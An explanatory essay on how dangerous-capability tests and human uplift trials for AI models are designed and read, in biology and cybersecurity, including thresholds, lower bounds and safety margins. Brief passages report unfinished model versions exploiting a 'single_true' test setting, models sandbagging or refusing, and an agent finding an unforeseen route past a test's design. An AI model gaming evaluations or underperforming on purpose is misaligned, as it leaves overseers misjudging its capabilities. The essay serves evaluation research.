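One of OpenAI's newer tests has almost the same structure as teacher forcing. It uses unpublished data from a 30-day experiment in which viruses that infect bacteria evolved alongside small rings of bacterial DNA. After each day of the experiment, the model is shown everything that has happened so far and assigns a score to every possible later mutation. The result is the negative log-likelihood of the mutations that appeared, so lower is better. GPT-6 Astra scored 13.13, and a version trained not to refuse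 scored 12.58, against a threshold of 9.40. If these are averages per mutation in natural logarithms, Astra typically gave a mutation that occurred a probability of about 1 in 500,000, and the threshold corresponds to about 1 in 12,000.

A good score would therefore not show that the model could forecast day 30 from day 1. The test can also penalize sound knowledge, because evolution involves chance and the model gets no credit for predicting a likely mutation that happened not to appear in this experiment.

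Two tests that OpenAI is retiring had less obvious faults. In one, the model had to say which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Exactly one always did, and some unfinished versions of the model worked this out from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". Someone who knew that only one protein would bind and picked at random would be right 20% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0%. In the other test, the model designed DNA and a second AI model predicted how well the design would work. A high score could have meant that the first model was better at biology or better at imitating the second model's mistakes.

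### Planning and judgment

Question-and-answer tests can miss limitations that appear when a model works more freely. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. It got 68% on one of them, World-Class Bio, which has open questions on subjects that only a handful of specialists know. But when SecureBio's scientists worked with the model on open-ended problems, they found that it still needed human input because its judgment was limited.

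Anthropic's reviewers found similar weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5.1. Its first plans were too optimistic, and it revised them readily when someone objected. Some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses, and some of its calculations of scale were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Its plans also didn't account for how errors build up over many steps. A troubleshooting question would reveal few of these faults, because an expert has already chosen the approach, the quantities and the order of work.

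The reviewers may not have seen the model at its best. They mostly used an earlier version with its safeguards removed, and Anthropic suspects these weaknesses were worse in that version. Better prompts and tools also helped with some of the weaknesses, but not with the shortage of new ideas.

Evaluators don't have to supply the plan when the work happens entirely on a computer. SecureBio's ReproBAIT gives an agent a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and asks it to rebuild the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions averaged 82% of the published performance. The paper provides substantial ground-truth context because it describes a method known to work, but the agent has to write the code, run it and deal with its own mistakes. ReproBAIT doesn't test physical work, for which evaluators need people in a laboratory.

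## What do trials with human users measure that tests of the model alone cannot?

Trials with human users measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do. A model can outscore most virologists on a written test without making its users much more capable. Users may not know what to ask, may reject a correct answer, or may understand the answer and still fail in the laboratory. Two large trials of 2025 models, one in biology and one in cybersecurity, found little statistically significant uplift in finished work. By April 2026, agents could do all the work in the cybersecurity trial with almost no help.

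### Comparing people with and without a model

In most of these trials, researchers randomly assign participants to a group that may use the model or a comparison group that may not. If participants chose their own group, those who picked the model might differ in skill or motivation, and the researchers couldn't tell what the model had contributed.

Suppose 12 of 40 people succeed with a model and 6 of 40 succeed without it. The uplift can be expressed as a difference of 15 percentage points, a ratio of 2, or an odds ratio of 2.4 (the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Researchers use all three, and they are easy to confuse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label for such studies because the word doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity being estimated, or the direction of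 the effect. Some trials find no effect or a negative one.

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials or were running one. Many of their difficulties concerned the comparison group. Uplift is relative to what that group may use, and a limit of "the internet" is hard to define now that search engines include AI-written answers. The limit is also hard to enforce because participants can open a chatbot at home, whereas the comparison group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, warns about such after-hours use and about participants sharing what they learn, both of which can make uplift look smaller than it is. Some researchers lend out restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty at the end so that they can exclude people who admit to cheating.

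Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives are different. The results also depend on participants' experience with AI. One interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. A trial measures how much a model helps people now, but a developer deciding on a release may need to know how much it will help them in two years.

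The researchers also choose the task, the time limit and whether the model's safeguards stay on. A trial can cover only a few of the possible routes to harm, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Participants always know whether they have the model, so their expectations can affect how hard they try. The 16 trials the interviewees described ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

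### Why the user changes the question

Suppose a task has five steps, a model gives the right advice at each step 80% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. Someone who follows the model exactly succeeds 33% of the time. An expert who corrects half of the model's errors raises the success rate per step to 90% and completes the task 59% of the time. A novice who corrects none, and spoils one correct step in ten by misunderstanding it, succeeds 19% of the time. Because of the expert's corrections, the model usually continues from correct earlier steps, as it would in a test with ground-truth context. With the novice, it often continues from its own mistakes or the novice's.

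A novice may gain more from the model than an expert does, even if the expert succeeds more often with it. For example, if the model raises the expert's success rate from 50% to 59% and the novice's from 0% to 19%, the uplift is 9 percentage points for the expert and 19 for the novice.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for the accuracy of written answers, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The experts' larger gain is also hard to interpret because they had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while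 the students had the ordinary version and lost time to its refusals.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants had no scientific background, and 47 had studied science or engineering. Access to several 2025 models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate because it reports an odds ratio.

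The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. On another set of biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. Most of the novices (83%) tried to check what the models told them, and greater deference to the models was associated with higher scores. Some novices probably rejected correct answers. A model's own score can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with it. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, but a few participants had found some of the questions online.

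For one task in this trial, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the published paper that describes the method at the center of the problem. The comparison group scored 58% and the group with models 53%, making this the only one of the eight sets in which the group with models did not score higher. If a model helps mainly by finding the right paper, giving that paper to everyone removes most of the uplift. Ground-truth context can thus raise a model's score when it works alone but lower its measured uplift, because the comparison group benefits too. However, this evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models refused some requests.

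### Scores for stages and finished results

OpenAI's 2024 trial, like the company's long-form questions for models, scored five stages of a biological weapons project separately. Within a stage, participants who missed an essential early step got no points for the later steps that depended on it, but failing one stage did not lower their score in the next. For safety, each stage concerned a different biological agent, so even five perfect answers would not have described a single complete project. The trial could therefore measure whether people found better information about each stage, but not whether more of them could complete a whole project.

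In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) required participants to produce physical results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone in a laboratory, with harmless materials, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the classifiers that block dangerous requests switched off. The researchers set goals but provided no protocols.

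The main outcome was completing three tasks that together stand in for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from the models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

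For each task, the next table shows the share of each group that reached the milestone and the share that finished the task. The main outcome combines the first three tasks.

| Task | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with models | Finished, internet only | Finished, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
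| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| RNA quantification | 9.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 10.4% |

None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, though cell culture came close. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was significant. The group with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner.

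The models appeared more helpful when progress was measured in smaller steps. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people with models than without completed the step. These results depend on one another, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In an analysis that accounted for this, the probability that the models helped people get further was 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

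The models' users were behind only in finishing molecular cloning, a step the main outcome required. The models gave usable instructions for cell culture but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong in cloning. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but both groups requested the correct materials at about the same rate. An evaluator who counted requests would have recorded progress even though many novices were only passing on the models' errors.

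Stage scores also don't show whether the same people succeed at each stage. Participants had to pass cell culture before starting virus production, so anyone who finished both cloning and virus production had completed all three tasks. If success at those two were unrelated, the rates in the table imply that 2.8% of the people with models and 2.2% of the others would have completed all three. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Both were higher, probably because skilled or persistent people tended to succeed at both tasks. The order also reversed, with the group without models ahead, but this could easily be chance, since only nine people completed all three tasks.

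Milestones could miss successes, as they did in the tests of agents by Højmark and colleagues. In virus production, 14 people with models finished but only 10 reached the milestone, so at least four finished without reaching it. This may be partly because the researchers lowered the standard for finishing after the trial, before they knew who had been in which group.

Even the main outcome involved some ground-truth context. The researchers gave participants correct DNA to start virus production, regardless of what they had made in the cloning task, and participants did not have to equip a laboratory. The completion rates therefore overstate how many could have carried out the whole project without this help in eight weeks, though some might have succeeded with more time.

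Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes better use of the data than counting the nine completions, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. The two results are compatible, because a person can write a feasible protocol and still be unable to carry it out. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual technique is easier to show than to describe.

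### RAND's two cyber studies

In cybersecurity, carrying out a good plan takes little or no manual work. Two studies by the research organization RAND show that a model that can run commands may not need a skilled user.

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks. Only half could use AI models. The uplift in completed attacks was generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without AI. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then ran the same challenges with AI agents.

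| | Trial with people | Test with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others from 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Who carried out the attack | A person advised by a chatbot | Claude Code, a program that lets the model run commands |
| Compared with | A randomly assigned group without AI | The people in the earlier trial |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
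| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agents solved all of them |

Running the agents on their whole set of challenges cost less than $20 in model use. Their instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

The second study used newer models that could act for themselves, and no novice had to carry out their advice. Because these things changed together, comparing the two studies can't show how much each change contributed. The second study also doesn't measure uplift in the usual sense, because it didn't randomly assign people to work with or without agents. RAND concludes that novices can now carry out such attacks, but it infers this from how little human help the agents needed. The inference is reasonable for these challenges, because a novice who can install the program and describe the goal has little left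 to do. But the simulated systems had no defenders, and in at least one result a model got an accidental head start from progress that a different model had left on the target.

The trial with people still provides information that the agents' results can't. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, and RAND suggests that AI gave them some basic skills or enough motivation to continue. Giving everyone the early answers would have removed much of this gain. Safeguards also reduced the help people got from the models. The models refused at least one request from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people had to ask at least three more times.

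### The case for more trials, and the objections

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that uplift should be a central measure of AI safety. Benchmarks leave out the user, and when people do take part in safety tests, they usually grade a model's answers instead of trying to use them. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, usually ends once the output appears, so nobody checks whether a person could act on it or could have found it with a search engine.

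They recommend testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The main measure is a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people alone}}.$$

Testing the AI alone shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its output. Zhang and colleagues had all three conditions, so they could see that novices using a model often did worse than the model alone. RAND tested the AI alone only in its follow-up, with newer models.

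If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, $U$ is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new capability, but in a small trial it can also happen by chance. If each of 25 people in a comparison group has a 2% chance of success, there is about a 60% chance that none of them will succeed.

Low power, meaning a small chance of detecting an effect of a given size, is a more general problem. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. A trial using the same kind of one-sided test would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to detect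 a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with that power.

However, Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of a worrying effect. The laboratory trial was large enough to provide evidence against an increase of that size, since its interval for the ratio ended at 2.62. Whether a trial is too small depends on how large an increase would be dangerous, which researchers have not agreed on. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend equivalence tests, which check whether an effect lies within limits set in advance. These tests prevent researchers from presenting a nonsignificant result as evidence of safety when the trial was just too small to find a difference.

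Larger trials take a lot of participants' time. Participants in the laboratory trial attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total, and nine people completed the main outcome. In trials on dangerous subjects, every participant also learns something about the subject, which is partly why OpenAI limited its 2024 trial to 100 people.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from a pilot study, arguing that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work rather than aim for statistical power. Such description can be valuable. In the cloning task, the records of what people requested explain more than the completion rates do. But a developer still needs completion rates to know whether more people could finish a dangerous project.

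By the time a trial's results are published, newer models have often replaced the ones it tested. GPT-5 came out midway through the laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended. RAND published its test of agents only four weeks after its trial with people. An evaluator can rerun a benchmark on a new model in hours or days, but has to recruit new participants to repeat a trial.

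Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a formula fitted to earlier trials, and running new trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is alarming. So far there is little data for fitting the formula. They list nine earlier evaluations, four of which did not disclose how many people took part. In Anthropic's trial for the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the uplift ratio for drafting a bioweapons acquisition plan was 2.1. In a later Anthropic trial of the same kind, the ratio for that model was 1.5, which was not statistically significant. A formula fitted to people using chatbots might also have missed the change that RAND found when agents took over the work.

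Researchers can't ethically ask people to carry out a real attack or make a pathogen, so human trials have to use safe stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Their standard for a good stand-in is loose. In the main text, a stand-in must explain at least a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks, but the appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6%. Researchers can check these predictions between safe tasks, but checking them for a dangerous task would require running the experiment that the stand-in was meant to replace.

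## Which error matters when a safety decision rests on the result?

The developer uses the results of tests and trials to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. If a test understates what the model can do, the developer may release it with too little protection, or may restrict a useful model unnecessarily if the test overstates it. A test used to rule out a capability must therefore not understate it, and one used to establish a capability must not overstate it. Whether ground-truth context makes a test less suitable also depends on whether the danger comes from a model helping people or acting alone.

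### Ruling a capability out or establishing it

Suppose half of the models a developer tests have some dangerous capability. On an easy test that gives hints, 95% of the models with the capability pass, but so do 40% of those without it. On a hard test that gives no hints, 50% of the models with the capability pass, and 2% of those without it. The table shows how likely a model is to have the capability after each result.

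| Test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, with hints | 70% | 8% |
| Hard, without hints | 96% | 34% |

Failing the easy test is good evidence that the model lacks the capability, and passing the hard test is good evidence that the model has it. Passing the easy test or failing the hard one leaves a lot of doubt.

Correct context can therefore help a developer rule out a dangerous capability. If a model can't finish an attack even when someone has completed the first stage for it, it probably can't finish one from the beginning. This reasoning holds only if the help makes the task easier, which isn't always true. Pakhomov and colleagues lowered agents' success rates by telling them that an unfinished step was done, and guidance may have misled some of the models in Cybench.

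*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a common form of this reasoning. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence stops most attackers, and the developer tests whether the model can make up for that absence. If it can't, the developer concludes that the risk is low, however good the model is at everything else. The conclusion is wrong if attackers can get around the bottleneck, much as Højmark's agents reached their goals without passing the prescribed milestones. A threat simulation, such as an uplift trial that covers a long sequence of steps, doesn't depend on the experts having picked the right bottleneck. It is much more expensive, so developers may save it for models that no longer face an obvious bottleneck.

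Good scores on single skills can't establish the whole capability. OpenAI defines a model with High cyber capability as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. When OpenAI assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it called excellent results on all three of its cyber tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. Its capture-the-flag tasks follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and its cyber range had no defenders and fewer distractions than a real network. The model passed six of the eight range scenarios outright but was not consistent enough on CVE-Bench, and OpenAI did not rate it High.

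Calling a test necessary means a poor score is enough to rule out the capability, so the test must not understate what the model can do. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model did not reach the High threshold, but recommended harder cyber tests and taking more care to ensure that outside testers bring out a model's full ability.

An understatement is also harder to notice later. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), if an assessment finds that a model has reached none of the capability thresholds, Google treats the risk as acceptable and can release the model. If the model has reached a critical threshold for misuse, Google develops safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone may discover during this work that the first result was too high, but a result that was too low doesn't lead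 to any such work.

### Helping people and acting alone

Developers' current frameworks contain thresholds for both kinds of danger. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, as current. Google's version 3.1 dates from April and was still the newest in September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The table paraphrases several thresholds from these two frameworks.

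| Developer | Area | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical and biological weapon | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them |
| Anthropic | New types of chemical and biological weapon | Stand in for a rare specialist on a well-funded team |
| Anthropic | AI research | "Fully substitute" for all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost |
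| Google | Cyberattacks | Give attackers enough uplift to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
| Google | AI research | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

When a threshold concerns how much a model helps its user, the developer has to assess the user as well as the model. If the user can correct the model's errors, a test with correct context may be more realistic than an unaided run, provided the user could supply that context. The well-funded team in Anthropic's threshold might include people with recent PhDs, who could plausibly write a nearly correct protocol for the model to troubleshoot. Someone with only an undergraduate degree probably couldn't. Anthropic wants to know whether the model can replace a leading specialist's insights, so if the evaluators supplied those insights, they couldn't test whether the model can provide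 them.

Even with realistic context, a high score includes what the user could have done without the model, so it doesn't measure uplift. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. A trial whose comparison group reads AI-written search results may therefore understate uplift by Google's definition.

When the threshold concerns autonomous action, each step the evaluation supplies removes a chance to fail that the model would face in reality. Suppose a research project has ten stages, and the model completes each one 90% of the time if the earlier ones are correct. If it can't recover from a failure, it will finish only about 35% of projects alone. But a person working with it would have to fix only about one stage per project, so the model could still save that person a lot of time.

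Both companies have separate thresholds for that kind of gain. Google's is met when a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Anthropic also considers its AI research threshold met if AI capabilities advance by two years' worth in one year and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Human help doesn't distort these measures because they cover the combined output of people and models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although models were starting to automate some parts of it with people still involved. Tests of those parts alone would have given a very different impression.

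Google's cyber threshold concerns uplift, while one way for a model to reach OpenAI's High rating is to automate whole operations. When o3 broke into Online Retailer after being given part of the attack code, the result was relevant to a threshold like Google's if a likely attacker could have written that code. It couldn't show that o3 could automate the whole operation. If o3 had failed even with the code, that would have been evidence against both uplift and automation.

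### What guidance asks of elicitation

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promise to use elicitation methods that minimize the risk of underestimating a model, including better prompts, extra training, more computing time and suitable tools. They also promise to at least match what the people likely to misuse the model could achieve. METR (2025) drew mainly on this chapter for a template that developers can adapt, which also calls for elicitation that avoids underestimates. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a January 2025 draft from the US standards agency NIST, advises developers to consider how malicious actors might improve a model, for instance with further training or added tools.

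Elicitation and help both raise scores and are easy to confuse. Giving a model a program that anyone can download is elicitation, but giving it a password it was supposed to find is help, and the result no longer measures what the model can do unaided. Evaluators can settle some doubtful cases by giving the model what a likely attacker would have. If attackers already share a working plan for a certain kind of intrusion, giving the model that plan matches the conditions of a real attack, though the result still doesn't show that the model could have made the plan itself.

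Google tests its models with tools, extra computing and other additions to approximate the systems that people will probably build with them. It still expects that others may work much harder to elicit dangerous capabilities than it does in its tests, so it concludes that it should interpret its results conservatively. It makes an exception for AI research, because it already has a strong incentive to get as much research as possible out of its models and doubts that others will put in much more effort. It may therefore use its own progress as evidence alongside the tests. That is reasonable as long as no rival or thief finds a much better way to use the same models.

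Refusals and deliberate underperformance can also make a model look less capable than it is, so developers often test versions that rarely refuse and look for signs that a model is holding back.

### When a result is a lower bound

Developers sometimes call their results a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better prompts, build better tools or let the model run for longer. Let $U$ be the success rate that testers measure without help, and $U^*$ the rate that the best possible elicitation would give. Let $H$ and $H^*$ be the same two rates with help. Leaving chance aside,

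$$U \le U^* \quad\text{and}\quad H \le H^*.$$

Neither inequality connects $H$ with $U^*$. A result with help is a lower bound on what the model could do with the same help, but it may exceed what the model could do unaided.

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of runs unaided and in 40% when given part of the solution. Suppose also that perfect elicitation would raise the unaided rate to 20%. A developer who gave 40% as a lower bound on unaided capability would be claiming twice the true figure. If perfect elicitation would instead raise the unaided rate to 60%, 40% would be a valid lower bound, but the aided test could not have shown this. The developer would need separate evidence that better elicitation would make up for the missing help.

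Chance can also cause error. Three successes in ten unaided runs prove that the model can succeed, but its true success rate could be as low as about 9% at 95% confidence.

Even a sound lower bound can't rule out a capability, because the true figure may be higher. A company that reports its low scores as lower bounds and still uses them to justify a release has to explain how much higher the true figure could be.

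### Safety margins

Developers can deal with this uncertainty by acting before a model's score reaches the dangerous level. Google sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level to warn that a model could reach that level before the next full assessment. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer analysis and a response plan, usually with added safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. Google also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, which limits the damage if a test has understated the model's abilities (Google DeepMind, 2025).

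Signatories of the EU code also promise a safety margin, which has to allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, improvements after the test, and safeguards that work less well than expected. These are good reasons to have a margin, but they don't determine its size. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level, Google can move the threshold. That may correct a badly placed threshold, but it also lets a company raise the threshold whenever a model reaches it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new lower thresholds for significant but less severe harm and criticizes the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment.

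A margin that looks wide on one test may also be narrow on another. For a task with ten steps, no recovery and the same success rate at every step, the rates are:

| Success at each step, given correct earlier steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Suppose the danger level is 60% on the whole task. A model that completes 35% of its runs would reach that level if its success rate at each step rose by only five percentage points, even though 35% seems comfortably below 60%. A developer who looks at both the whole-task and per-step scores is less likely to be surprised.

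A fixed margin also cannot correct for help whose effect on the score is unknown. When Yang and colleagues removed teacher forcing, one edited model lost 8 points and another lost 38. A ten-point allowance would have covered the first loss but fallen 28 points short of the second.

### Success with help as an early warning

A model's success with help can give developers time to prepare before it succeeds unaided, as happened with Online Retailer. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* similarly puts cheap preliminary tests and "pre-hazard" thresholds before the tests and thresholds for hazardous capabilities, though it doesn't rely specifically on tests with help.

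The main objection is that nobody knows how much time will pass between success with help and success without it. The missing step may be much harder than the steps the model can already do, so the warning may come years too early and developers may learn to ignore it. The warning may also come too late, because a model that fails with help at one assessment could succeed without it at the next, especially now that capabilities change so much within a year. Some models will give no warning because they find a route the designers of the help did not foresee, as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did in Leaked Token.

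The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. If success with help only leads to a more realistic test, the developer has to do a few more runs or, at worst, another trial with people. If it leads straight to restrictions, the burden falls on ordinary users. The Frontier Model Forum allows for either response when a model overcomes a bottleneck. Further testing seems the better default for a threshold about autonomous action, where the help may account for most of the success. For a threshold about assistance, precautionary safeguards are easier to justify because the same result may already be close to the danger.

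### What a published result should disclose

*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* argues that readers should be able to trace a safety claim back to its evidence. To do that, they need to know what the evaluators tested and compared it with, the rule for the threshold, the safeguards in place, whether anyone tried to defeat those safeguards, and what remains uncertain. The account of what the evaluators tested should include any context they supplied, since a model given half a solution faces a different task from one given only a goal. OpenAI did this well for its first cyber range by publishing separate results for each level of help.

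The reporting standard STREAM calls for developers of chemical and biological tests to describe how they elicited the model's abilities and how they scored the answers. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends publishing results from before and after the developer adds safeguards, because most companies report only one. Without both, a reader may not be able to tell whether a low score reflects weak ability or good safeguards.

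Sometimes the help, such as an expert's protocol, is too dangerous to publish. Anthropic can remove such sensitive details from the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, which include the evaluations it relied on and their results. It marks each removal and briefly explains it where possible. Outside reviewers can see nearly everything and judge whether the removals were justified, and Anthropic wants them to know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. But its policy guarantees a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the removals are so extensive that the public can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one.
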